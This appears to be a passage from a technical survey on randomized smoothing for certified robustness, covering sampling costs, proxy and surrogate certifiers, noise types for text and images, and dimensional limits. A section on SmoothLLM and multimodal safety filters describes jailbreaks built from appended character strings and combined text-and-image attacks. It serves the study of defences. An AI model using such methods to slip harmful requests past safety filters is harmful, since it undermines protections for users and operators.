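In these experiments, Voráček enlarged the sample by 10% between checks instead of doubling it. The betting method's advantage over fixed sample sizes depends on the network. After retraining, the method needed 2,206 copies at radius 0.5, compared with 4,150 for the fixed sizes, but at radius 2.0 it needed only about a sixth fewer.

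All of these methods keep the guarantee for each input and need only labels. The certifier gives up the largest provable radius, because sampling stops once there are enough votes to decide whether the chosen radius holds. Estimating $p_A$ precisely still takes many copies. Voráček's methods needed about 200,000 per image, twice the standard number, to narrow the range of possible values to 0.01. Park and colleagues tested two adaptive methods set to lose little of the radius, and on CIFAR-10 these still used an average of 5,883 and 7,281 copies out of a possible 10,000.

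Images close to the threshold also need many copies, since halving the distance to it roughly quadruples the number required. An attacker could submit such images to increase the operator's computing costs. The operator can limit this by setting a maximum number of copies per image and having the system abstain when it reaches that maximum.

Related stopping rules exist for majority votes over a language model's answers, where the aim is to find the most frequent answer and there is no attacker. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) runs a betting game for each answer and divides $\alpha$ among the answers in order of first appearance, so the leading answer does not have to be named in advance. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) found that its valid stopping rule could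 not stop before the 53rd sample at a 5% error level, so it saved no samples when the limit was 20. Much of that delay comes from the rule itself, since Voráček's betting game can establish a majority for a label named in advance after seven unanimous votes at the same error level.

### Approving inputs with a calibrated proxy

Zargarbashi and colleagues save more computation by weakening the guarantee. Their proxy certificate is a fast test that accepts or rejects each input. It may accept an input even though the attacker has changed its label, but calibration limits how often this happens on average.

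In their experiments, the proxy adds noise to the input once, runs the model and approves if the model's score for the predicted label is above a threshold $\lambda$. The operator chooses $\lambda$ before deployment:

1. Collect a few hundred clean inputs of the kind the system will receive. They need no labels.
2. Run the full smoothing certificate on each one at the chosen radius $r$.
3. Run the proxy once on a noisy copy of each input.
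4. Count the inputs that the proxy approves but the full certificate does not, and choose the lowest $\lambda$ that keeps this count within a limit.

Only inputs without a full certificate count as risky. If a clean input is certified at radius $r$, approving any perturbed version of it within $r$ is safe. Calibration on clean inputs can therefore protect against attacks the operator has never seen.

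The limit has to allow for the attacker's influence on the proxy as well. To keep false approvals at or below a rate $a$ under attack, the calibration uses the stricter rate

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(a)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

The stricter rate comes from applying the smoothing bound in Theorem 1 to the proxy's probability of approving a noisy input. For $a=5\%$, $r=0.14$ and $\sigma=0.5$, it is 2.7%. With 500 calibration images, the proxy may approve at most 12 images that lack a full certificate.

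The table gives the results on ImageNet with these settings and a ResNet-50.

| Method | Images certified or approved | Runs of the model per image |
|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing certificate | 70.06% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 51 |
| Proxy, then full certificate if rejected | 72.35% | 829 on average |

Each query takes 51 runs, one for the proxy and 50 for the votes that determine the label. Calibrating on 500 images takes about a million runs, and the proxy saves that many over roughly 500 queries. With the proxy, 48.53% of images were both correctly labelled and approved, compared with 56.08% with the full certificate.

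The fallback version approves more images than the full certificate because it also approves the 2.29% of images that the proxy approved and the full certificate did not. Some of these images may still be stable. The average of 829 runs is based on the proxy rejecting 39.9% of images. The second row implies a rejection rate of 43.9%, which would raise the average to about 907 runs.

The savings shrink quickly as the radius grows. At radius 0.5, 29% of images passed the proxy alone, compared with 55% for the full certificate, and the fallback version needed only about a quarter fewer runs than full certification. At radius 0.75, no images passed the proxy. Heavier calibration helps at these radii. For a vision transformer behind a diffusion denoiser, using 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image raised the share that passed the proxy at radius 0.75 from zero to 38.9%, compared with 59.8%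 for the full certificate.

An average error rate of 5% is a much weaker guarantee than a failure probability of 0.1% for every input. The 5% is a share of all inputs, so if the proxy approves 56% of them, up to one approval in eleven could be false. Errors can also be concentrated in certain classes. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, about 12% of the approved cats and deer lacked a full certificate, compared with about 4% of the approved ships. The guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so the rate for a single set can be higher, as in one experiment at radius zero, where it was 5.79%.

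Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the attacker perturbs inputs but does not choose which clean inputs arrive, so their guarantee does not cover someone who finds one vulnerable image and submits it repeatedly. They suggest using the method where occasional errors are tolerable, such as in auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs deserve the full certificate.

The tested proxy also needs the model's scores. With label-only access, a single noisy copy shows only whether the label matched, so there is no threshold to adjust. A proxy based on several labels might work, but it would need its own correction for the attacker's influence.

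### Training a second network to predict the vote

Park and colleagues replace the vote with a second network, the surrogate, which predicts the label frequencies from the noiseless input. To train it, they ran the base classifier on up to 10,000 noisy copies of each training image and recorded the label counts. They then compared the surrogate's predictions with sampled bounds on separate calibration images and chose an amount to subtract from every predicted $p_A$ so that overestimates would be rare. They use the reduced value in the usual radius formula.

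Certification then takes a single run of the surrogate. On four image datasets, the share of images it labelled correctly with a positive radius was within 0.84 percentage points of the share obtained by sampling 10,000 noisy copies of each image. The computation saved by using the surrogate matched the computation used to train it after 50,000 to 100,000 queries, or after about 200,000 when compared with adaptive sampling on CIFAR-10.

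Both sides of that accuracy comparison used a failure level of 25%, far above the usual 0.1%, so the surrogate's bound may be too high on a quarter of inputs. As with the proxy, the guarantee is an average over inputs that resemble the calibration set. But Park and colleagues make no correction for attacks, and an input changed by an attacker no longer comes from the same distribution. The system also returns the surrogate's label, which the certificate for $g$ does not cover, so a small perturbation may change the answer.

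The training targets are label counts, so an outsider could in principle collect them through an API. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that would take 500 million queries, which would cost $500,000 at a tenth of a cent each. The surrogates in the main experiments also started from the base classifier's weights, which an outsider with only label access would not have.

### Replacing the noisy runs with a calculation

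*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* approximates how noise would affect the model's output. Its method runs the network once on the clean input and computes the Jacobian, a table of how fast each internal feature changes with each input value. Treating the network as linear around the input, it converts the input noise into a Gaussian distribution over the class scores. It then approximates the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. It draws 100,000 lists from this distribution, counts how often each label has the highest probability, and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound and a radius from the counts. These draws take little computation because they do not involve the network.

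The speedups are large, especially on small devices that cannot process many copies in parallel.

| Device and model | Sampling | Laplace-Bridged Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Server, CIFAR-10 | 9.8 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Server, ImageNet | 123.5 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| Jetson Orin Nano, ResNet-110 | 91.8 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Raspberry Pi 4, SqueezeNet | 690.9 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

The last row shows a 494-fold speedup. For comparison, Voráček's betting method, which needs only labels, took 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image in the same paper.

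Laplace-Bridged Smoothing needs the network's internal features, their Jacobian, the last layer's weights and an estimate of the uncertainty in those weights, so it cannot work from labels alone.

Its guarantee also differs from that of ordinary smoothing, although the paper describes the certificates as formally valid. The Clopper–Pearson bound covers the random draws from the Dirichlet distribution. It holds for $p_A$ only if that distribution matches the labels $f$ would give to real noisy copies. The paper proves that the Dirichlet step is accurate when the class scores vary little, but it does not bound the error from treating the network as linear. That approximation assumes small noise, but noise with $\sigma=0.5$ on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28.

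The paper's results suggest that the error is severe. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$, with networks trained without noise, the paper reports that ordinary sampling labelled 8.4% of images correctly with a positive radius, compared with 85.4% for Laplace-Bridged Smoothing. Sampling with 100,000 copies would detect nearly every image on which the correct label had a majority. If both methods used the same network, as the description of the experiment implies, then the calculation certified a nonexistent majority on about 77% of the test images.

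## Other noise, other attacks and text

The proof behind the Gaussian radius needs only two overlapping noise distributions, one around the original input and one around the attacked input, and the event that $f$ returns $A$. The noise can therefore have any distribution for which the certifier can calculate this overlap, and the inputs can be texts, files or anything else that a program can perturb at random.

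### The general recipe

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma to a wide range of noise distributions. For one attacked input $x'$, the calculation is the same as in the earlier example with four cells. It ranks the possible noisy copies by how much likelier they are under the noise around $x'$ than under the noise around $x$, then gives label $A$ to those with the lowest ratios until their total probability under the noise around $x$ reaches $p_A$. The certificate holds if, for every $x'$ within the attacker's reach, the copies labelled $A$ have a total probability above one half under the noise around $x'$.

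When the inputs are discrete, many copies can have the same ratio, and the worst classifier may return $A$ on only part of the last group. In the four-cell example, suppose $p_A$ is 0.75 instead of 0.7. Cells 1 and 2 hold 70% of the copies of $x$, so the worst classifier also returns $A$ on a quarter of cell 3 to reach 75%. It then returns $A$ on 30% + 7.5% = 37.5% of the copies of the attacked input.

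For most noise in high dimensions, sorting the copies is too hard. Yang and colleagues therefore also work out how fast an attacker can change the vote. Let $v(p)$ be the fastest rate, per unit of distance, at which an event of probability $p$ can become more likely as the input moves. The labels other than $A$ start with a combined share of $1-p_A$ and must reach one half before $A$ can lose its majority, so the radius is at least

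$$R=\int_{1-p_A}^{1/2}\frac{dp}{v(p)}.$$

For Gaussian noise, this integral gives the familiar $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

### Uniform noise against ℓ1 perturbations

Uniform noise adds to each coordinate a number drawn evenly from $-\lambda$ to $\lambda$. The noisy copies of $x$ then fill a cube with sides of length $2\lambda$, and the copies of $x+\delta$ fill the same cube shifted by $\delta$. Where the cubes overlap, the two densities are equal. Elsewhere, a copy can come from only one of the two inputs. The worst classifier returns $A$ wherever only copies of $x$ can land and never where only copies of $x+\delta$ can land, so the vote for $A$ can fall by at most the fraction of the cube outside the overlap:

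$$1-\prod_i\left(1-\frac{|\delta_i|}{2\lambda}\right)\le\frac{\|\delta\|_1}{2\lambda}.$$

$A$ keeps its majority as long as $\|\delta\|_1$ is below

$$R=2\lambda\left(p_A-\tfrac12\right).$$

With $\lambda=1$ and $p_A=0.9$, the ℓ1 radius is 0.8. The maximum radius is $\lambda$, when $p_A=1$. At $\alpha=0.001$, 100 unanimous votes certify 87% of that maximum.

Gaussian and Laplace noise also give ℓ1 certificates. The Gaussian ℓ2 radius is a valid ℓ1 radius, because a perturbation's ℓ2 norm is never larger than its ℓ1 norm. For Laplace noise with scale $b$, Zhang and colleagues recover the known radius $-b\log(2(1-p_A))$ from their optimisation argument. The table compares the three ℓ1 radii when each kind of noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ per coordinate.

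| $p_A$ | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $0.35\sigma$ | $0.25\sigma$ | $0.16\sigma$ |
| 0.9 | $1.39\sigma$ | $1.28\sigma$ | $1.14\sigma$ |
| 0.99 | $1.70\sigma$ | $2.33\sigma$ | $2.77\sigma$ |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius when the vote is close and the smallest when it is nearly unanimous. Close votes matter more in practice, because a developer who wants a large radius raises the noise until many votes become close. On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues certified 49% of images at ℓ1 radius 1 with uniform noise and 40% with Laplace noise. At radius 4, they certified 25% with uniform noise and 14% with Laplace. Training the network to give similar outputs on clean and noisy images raised the uniform results to 55% at radius 1 and 39% at radius 4.

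Yang and colleagues proved that, for inputs that barely win the vote, the best noise shape against ℓ1 perturbations is a cube, even though the ℓ1 ball is a diamond, as is Laplace noise. Against ℓ2 perturbations the best shape is a sphere, which Gaussian noise already has. Zhang and colleagues argue that Gaussian noise is still a poor choice in high dimensions because nearly all of it lands far from the original image, and they report better ℓ2 results with noise more concentrated at the centre. Yang and colleagues tested several sphere-shaped alternatives, including some of the same general form, and none surpassed the Gaussian.

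### Dropping features

Some attackers change a few features by any amount, for example by repainting ten pixels. The relevant distance is then the number of changed features, often called the ℓ0 distance. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) defend against such attacks by hiding most of the input. In each noisy copy, they keep $k$ of the $d$ features, chosen at random, and mark the rest as missing.

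Suppose an attacker changes $\rho$ features. If a copy keeps none of them, it looks exactly the same as it would have without the attack, so $f$ has no way to react. The vote can therefore move by at most the chance that a copy keeps at least one changed feature:

$$\Delta=1-\frac{\binom{d-\rho}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}.$$

The certificate holds when $p_A-\Delta>\tfrac12$. With $d=100$, $k=10$ and $\rho=2$,

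$$\Delta=1-\frac{90\times89}{100\times99}\approx0.19,$$

so any $p_A$ above 0.69 certifies the label against all changes to two features. With these settings, even a unanimous vote cannot certify more than six. As with uniform noise, a copy either could have come from both inputs equally often or could have come from only one of them, so no better bound is possible from $p_A$ alone.

Keeping fewer features strengthens the certificate but makes the classifier less accurate. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the smoothed classifier was about 32% accurate with $k=5$ and 97% accurate with $k=45$. At $k=45$, the median certificate covered 8 changed pixels, which requires a $p_A$ of about 0.88, and the largest possible certificate is 11 pixels. Attacks had to alter a median of 31 pixels to change the label.

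A concurrent method by Lee and colleagues replaced pixels with random values instead of dropping them. Its median certificates were 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet, compared with 8 and 16 for dropping pixels. Dropping probably works better because a network can learn to ignore a pixel marked as missing, whereas a random value looks like real data.

Levine and Feizi gave their networks extra colour channels so that dropped pixels were encoded differently from every real colour. A certifier with label-only access cannot change the input format but can set the dropped pixels to grey. The certificate stays sound because this replacement counts as part of $f$, although an ordinary classifier may do badly on mostly grey images.

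### Deletion noise and edit distance

Feature dropping applies directly to text if each word is a feature and the noise masks words at random. The resulting certificate covers only attacks that replace words in place. Inserting one word at the start of a text shifts every later word by one position, so almost every position counts as changed.

Edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another, suits text better. The sequences can consist of words, bytes or tokens, which are the words and word fragments that language models read. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies robustness in edit distance with noise that deletes each token independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$ and closes the gaps.

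If the attacker substitutes $r$ tokens, the noise deletes all of them with probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$, and what remains is the same as without the attack. The vote can therefore fall by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^r$, which gives the certified radius

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log\left(\tfrac32-p_A\right)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor.$$

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. RS-Del proves that the same formula covers any mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even though the noise only deletes. Deletion is enough because it can reduce two texts of different lengths to the same shorter text.

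Limiting the attacker to one kind of edit can increase the radius a great deal. The table uses $p_{\text{del}}=0.9$ and $p_A=0.95$.

| What the attacker may do | Certified number of edits |
|---|---|
| Delete tokens | 21 |
| Insert tokens | 6 |
| Substitute tokens, or mix all three | 5 |

Deletions do little harm because the noise would have removed most of those tokens anyway. A system that checks received texts for inserted words needs a certificate against deletions, so it can use the figure of 21.

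The exact worst-case calculation is intractable for edit distance because many different deletions can produce the same shorter text. Huang and colleagues instead compare the two texts using their longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that appears in both in the same order. Their proof ignores some votes that $A$ might keep, so the radius is safe but not the largest possible.

They tested the method on malware detection, where the tokens are the bytes of a program. At $p_{\text{del}}=99.5\%$, the detector received one byte in 200, but its accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 96.5%. Its certified accuracy was 91% at 128 byte edits, using on the order of 1,000 queries per file. The median radius was 137 bytes, and the formula's maximum at that deletion rate is 138. At lower deletion rates, the median equalled the maximum, so the noise limited the certificates more than the votes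 did. A radius of 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file's length, and four of the six published attacks they tried made far larger changes.

A single deletion rate suits some texts better than others. At 90%, a 20-word review shrinks to about two words, while a 500-word article keeps about 50. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate with the length of the text. This requires a new proof, because an insertion changes the length and therefore the deletion rate. Compared with earlier methods, AdaptDel and a tuned variant increased the average certified radius by more than 50% and reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points.

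The paper also reports that the number of texts inside the certified region grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 500-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this corresponds to only four or five more edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by several million.

### When a small edit changes the meaning

Deleting the word "not" can reverse the right label for a text, whereas a small ℓ2 perturbation rarely changes the right label for an image. A sentiment classifier with a certified radius of one edit must give "I did not enjoy it" and "I did enjoy it" the same label, which is wrong for one of them. Huang and colleagues raise this objection to word-substitution certificates, and it applies to edit distance too. Edit certificates make more sense for detecting spam or malware, or for classifying long articles by topic, because a few tokens seldom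 decide the true label in those tasks.

A certificate can instead cover only replacements from a fixed list of synonyms. The noise then swaps words for similar ones. *CluCERT* (2025), for example, masks random words, fills the gaps with similar words and takes a vote over the labels. The certificate does not cover attacks that use a synonym missing from the list.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, used an encoder network to convert text into a list of numbers, then added Gaussian noise to the numbers. They certified 76.5% of film reviews against synonym swaps. This required bounding how far a swap can move the encoder's output, which they did using the encoder's weights, so the method does not work with label-only access.

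### Language models as classifiers

A language model can serve as a base classifier if a system reduces its output to one of a fixed set of labels. The proof holds for a model of any size, but each vote requires a full run of the model, so sample sizes are small. The table gives three recent examples.

| | What the noise changes | Runs per input | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2025 | Deletes tokens | 5,000 | Edits to the text |
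| Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026 | Deletes tokens | 2,000 | Inserted tokens |
| Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing, 2026 | Adds Gaussian noise to network measurements | 220 | ℓ2 changes to those measurements |

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applies smoothing to a detector that uses a language model. The detector measures features of a network connection, such as packet counts and port numbers, writes them into a prompt and asks the model to name the type of traffic. An attacker cannot edit the prompt directly but can change some of the features. The method adds noise only to those features (14 of 25 in one dataset) before the detector writes the prompt. The prompt and the language model together form $f$, so the ordinary Gaussian radius applies to the features that receive noise.

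Li tested two models with eight billion parameters each, using 20 votes to pick the label and 200 to bound its probability. On two datasets, the share of inputs certified at radius 0.05 was between 14% and 57% after ordinary fine-tuning, and between 68% and 100% after fine-tuning on noisy training copies. On a third dataset, fine-tuning on noisy copies gave only 4% and 10%, and doubling the number of copies raised this to 76% and 69%.

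Adding noise to all 25 features made one model abstain on 68% of inputs instead of 8%. Most of that difference came from training on one kind of noise and testing on another. Against a model trained with noise on every feature, the targeted method led by only 4 to 19 points.

Some simple attacks fall outside these certificates. A TCP flag, an on/off marker in a packet header, is either 0 or 1, so flipping it moves the input by a distance of 1. At $\sigma=0.25$, even 200 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 0.456, so the certificate does not cover an attacker who flips a flag. Li nevertheless calls the certificate conservative for flags, because a perturbation of 0.15 cannot push a flag past the halfway point. At $\sigma=1$, the largest possible radius is 1.83, enough for three flips. The median certified radius reached that maximum for one model on one dataset, but for another model-dataset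 pair it was 0.96, not enough for a single flip.

An attacker may change both the text and an image in one request to a safety filter. Suppose a text attack alone could lower the "unsafe" vote from 90% to 55%, and an image attack alone could do the same. Either attack alone leaves a majority for "unsafe", but the two together may not. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore certifies against both changes at once. The noise on the text is independent of the noise on the image, so the likelihood ratio for the pair is the product of the two ratios, and the general recipe sorts the pairs by that product.

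A simpler bound applies the two arguments one after the other. If $p_A$ is 0.95 and the text attack can lower it by at most 0.19, it stays at or above 0.76. Gaussian image noise with $\sigma=0.5$ then certifies an image radius of 0.35, down from 0.82 without the text attack. The joint calculation always certifies a radius at least as large as this bound does.

Their filter also lowers $\tau$, the unsafe share above which it calls a request unsafe. The radius for an image attack is then $\sigma(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(\tau))$, the same formula as for guaranteeing an answer under attack. At $\sigma=0.5$ and an unsafe share of 60%, lowering $\tau$ from 0.5 to 0.1 increases the radius from 0.13 to 0.77. The filter must use the same $\tau$ on live requests, so lowering it blocks more harmless ones. The larger radius protects only the "unsafe" label, which suits a filter because attackers mainly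 want harmful requests to pass as safe.

Dropping features certified no images at any dropping rate on this task, which used memes whose picture and caption are harmless separately but harmful together. Randomly removing parts of each usually destroyed the combination.

### Voting defences that assume the attack is fragile

Some defences use the same kind of vote but have much weaker guarantees. *SmoothLLM* (2023) protects chatbots against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. Many jailbreaks add a string of odd characters to the end of a harmful request. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and checks whether most of the answers are harmful.

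Its guarantee assumes that the jailbreak always fails once at least $k$ characters of the added string have changed. Given this assumption, one can calculate the probability that enough changes land on the string and the probability that most copies are then harmless. The votes do not establish the assumption, which concerns how the model reacts to prompts nobody has tested. A smoothing certificate does not need such an assumption because it covers every classifier that could have produced the observed votes.

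Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with seven billion parameters and found that it rarely holds. The attack success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, and in one case the fitted curve levelled off at about 4% instead of reaching zero. They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of sufficiently altered prompts still succeed, and estimated $\varepsilon$ from known attacks.

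This describes past attacks more accurately, but a new attack designed to survive random changes could have a much higher $\varepsilon$. The analysis also excludes attackers who adapt to the altered copies. The result is a forecast for a familiar type of attack, not a proof about all prompts within some distance.

A true certificate against such strings is possible in principle but requires extreme noise. In one of Kumarappan and Mehrotra's examples, the sizes are those of a 240-character prompt that may contain 100 inserted characters. At $p_A=0.95$, using deletion noise to prove that the prompt would get the same label without them requires deleting about 97.7% of all characters. Each copy would keep five or six characters, too few for any filter to judge the request.

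### Outputs that are not a single label

Smoothing can still certify a complicated output if the system turns it into yes/no events. For example, a segmentation model gives every pixel of a photograph a label such as road, car or person. The certifier can take a separate vote for each pixel using the same noisy copies, which requires no extra queries. To make all the certificates simultaneously valid, it can divide $\alpha$ among the pixels. For a million pixels, 100 copies and an overall $\alpha$ of 0.001, this lowers the largest possible radius from $1.50\sigma$ to $0.89\sigma$. Pixels near the edges of objects will often get split votes, and the system abstains on them.

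Object detectors return boxes, and the number of boxes may differ from one noisy copy of the image to the next, so there is no fixed list of answers to vote on. The operator can instead ask a fixed question, such as whether any box marked "person" touches a given part of the image.

When the output is a single number, such as the position of a box's left edge, the median over the noisy copies can replace the majority. The Gaussian bound then limits how much a perturbation can change the probability that the number is at most $t$. After a perturbation of size $\sigma$, the new median must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original results, for example between 118 and 124 pixels. The calculation assumes that every copy yields exactly one such number, so the system needs a rule for matching boxes between copies. It also needs the detector's coordinates, not just its labels.

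Free text has no natural majority, since a chatbot may word its answer differently for every copy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes how SmoothLLM instead uses a judge program to mark each response as a jailbreak or not, takes a majority vote over the marks, and returns one of the responses whose mark agrees with the majority. If the same design used deletion noise in place of SmoothLLM's character changes, it could provide a real certificate for the majority mark. That certificate would not cover the wording or truth of the returned response, and it would be subject to the judge's mistakes.

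Label certificates do not help when the attacker can rewrite the whole input. A paraphrased request may share almost no tokens with the original, which puts it far outside any edit radius, even though a person would read the two as the same. Label certificates also do not certify a long conversation turn by turn, because the model's answer at each step depends on the earlier turns, and the attacker can read that answer before choosing the next message.

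## How large a radius labels can certify

Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 2 proves that no certifier can get a larger ℓ2 radius from $p_A$ alone. The theorem assumes that the certifier sees only labels, reduces them to the single number $p_A$, and samples only from the noise used in the vote. A customer of a commercial API has to work with labels, but can count them in other ways or query the model with other noise.

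### Small changes to every pixel

The restrictions matter most for ℓ∞ perturbations, which may change every input value a little. Gaussian smoothing covers these indirectly, through its ℓ2 guarantee. If no value changes by more than $a$, the perturbation's ℓ2 size is at most $a\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. An ℓ2 radius of $R$ therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of $R/\sqrt d$.

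A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so $\sqrt d$ is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 then guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.0013, or about 0.33/255. This is a third of one brightness level. If the attacker can only change values by whole levels, the ℓ∞ guarantee allows no change at all. (The ℓ2 guarantee still covers a change of one level in about 16,000 of the values.)

Certifying robustness to the usual ℓ∞ benchmark of 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2 at this image size. Even 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only $3.81\sigma$, so $\sigma$ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

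Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might give guarantees for general ℓp norms. The ℓp norm adds up the $p$-th powers of the absolute changes and takes the $p$-th root. A larger $p$ gives more weight to the largest changes, and ℓ∞ is the limit as $p$ grows. In 2020, several groups proved that for $p$ above 2, the radius shrinks as the dimension grows, whatever noise distribution is used.

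### Why other noise does not remove the barrier

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine, Goldstein and Feizi, 2020) proves that, for a large class of noise distributions that are independent and identically distributed across coordinates, the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks at least as fast as $d^{1/p-1/2}$ when $p>2$. For ℓ∞, this rate is $1/\sqrt d$, the same as for Gaussian noise.

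To see where the rate comes from, suppose there are two labels and the noise in each coordinate has mean zero and standard deviation $s$.

1. Let the attacker change every value by the same amount, up or down, with a total ℓp size of $r$. The ℓ2 length of this perturbation is $L=r\,d^{1/2-1/p}$.
2. Measure the noise along the direction of the perturbation. Its standard deviation there is still $s$, however many coordinates there are.
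3. Let $f$ return $A$ on the half-space that contains $x$ and ends halfway to $x+\delta$. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share $4s^2/L^2$ of the noisy copies of either input crosses the boundary.
4. If $L\ge 2s/\sqrt{1-p_A}$, that share is at most $1-p_A$. Then $A$ gets at least $p_A$ of the vote at $x$ and less than half at $x+\delta$.

A certifier who knows only $p_A$ cannot exclude this classifier, so the certified radius satisfies

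$$r\le\frac{2s}{\sqrt{1-p_A}}\;d^{\frac1p-\frac12}.$$

With $s=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, no independent noise can certify an ℓ∞ radius above about 2.1/255 on a 224 × 224 image. Gaussian noise certifies 0.42/255, so better noise might increase the radius by a factor of up to five in this example, but the radius would still shrink as $1/\sqrt d$.

Correlated noise does not avoid the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allowed any noise distribution and asked how large the noise must be. They required a certificate of radius $r$ for every base classifier whenever the top label leads the runner-up by more than a margin $m$. For $p\ge2$, the noise $\varepsilon$ must then satisfy

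$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon\|_2^2\ge\frac{r^2d^{\,2-2/p}}{800}\cdot\frac{1-m}{m^2}.$$

For ℓ∞, the average variance per value must grow in proportion to $d$. Blum and colleagues also proved that the same growth applies to at least 99% of the values, so the large variance cannot be confined to a few pixels. They conclude that dividing the Gaussian ℓ2 radius by $\sqrt d$ is almost optimal for ℓ∞.

At actual image sizes, the theorem's lower bound on the noise is far below what Gaussian smoothing needs. For a radius of 8/255, a 224 × 224 image and a vote of 75% to 25%, the bound is about 0.61 per value, while Gaussian noise needs a $\sigma$ of about 18. The theorem shows how fast the noise must grow with image size, but its constant is too loose to show that smoothing must fail at this size.

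Yang and colleagues proved the most general result. They allow the noise distribution to change from one input to another, so a system that selects $\sigma$ for each image is covered too. They assume two things about a useful smoothing scheme:

- If $A$ gets at least $\tfrac12+s$ of the vote at $x$, it keeps at least half the vote at every input within distance $r$, for every base classifier.
- For any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base classifier gives label probabilities that differ by at least $\ell$ between them.

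The second condition prevents a trivial solution, in which the noise is so wide that all inputs look the same. If $s$ is small enough compared with $\ell$, then

$$r\le K\left(\frac{s}{\ell}\right)^{1/4}\min\left(1,\;d^{\frac1p-\frac12}\right)$$

for a constant $K$ that does not depend on the dimension. Their proof treats smoothing as a map from inputs to probability distributions. A useful scheme must roughly preserve distances, and a known geometric property of high-dimensional ℓ∞ space makes this impossible without heavy distortion. Gaussian noise achieves the best possible rate for every $p$.

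Yang and colleagues proved the result for two labels. It also covers current methods for many labels, because these bound the top two labels separately. They left open whether a method that used all the labels jointly could do better.

### The ℓ2 bound and the meaning of fixed noise

For ℓ2, the bound of Yang and colleagues does not shrink with the dimension. Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, seem to contradict this, since they report an ℓ2 barrier proportional to $1/\sqrt d$ for all continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin. As *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates their result, the certified radius satisfies

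$$R<\frac{5}{\sqrt d}\,\Psi^{-1}\left(\frac{p_A}{1-5\times10^{-7}}\right),$$

where $\Psi^{-1}(p)$ is the radius of the ball around $x$ that contains a share $p$ of the noisy copies. The 2024 paper reads this as a radius that diminishes as $d$ grows.

Gaussian noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt d$, so $\Psi^{-1}$ is also close to $\sigma\sqrt d$ and the bound is about $5\sigma$, which doesn't depend on $d$. At $\sigma=0.5$, the bound is about 2.5 for both a CIFAR-10 image and a full-size ImageNet picture. It falls as $1/\sqrt d$ only if the total length of the noise stays fixed, so that each pixel receives less noise as the image gets larger. An example on Wu and colleagues' poster lowers $\sigma$ as the dimension grows.

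At a fixed $\sigma$, the bound hardly restricts current practice, because 100,000 copies can certify at most $3.81\sigma$ even without it. Wu and colleagues note that training on noisy images can partly ease the limitation, presumably because it lets a classifier tolerate a longer noise vector.

### Larger images and larger noise

Cohen and colleagues argued that a classifier can tolerate more noise on larger images, because noise averages out when neighbouring pixels show the same thing. Shrinking a 224 × 224 image to 32 × 32 averages blocks of 49 values, which divides the noise level by 7. If the small version is still recognisable at $\sigma=0.25$, the large one should be recognisable at $\sigma=1.75$.

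The ℓ2 radius and $\sqrt d$ would then both grow by a factor of 7, so the ℓ∞ radius would not change. For example, a smoothed classifier that certifies an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on the small images would certify 3.5 on the large ones, and the ℓ∞ radius would be about 2.3/255 for both.

This is compatible with the barrier theorems. Yang and colleagues' condition for ℓ∞ requires the smoothing scheme to distinguish any two images that differ in only one value, from black to white. An image classifier rarely needs to do that. If the classes differ in thousands of pixels, a much larger $\sigma$ can hide any difference confined to one pixel and still leave the classes distinguishable.

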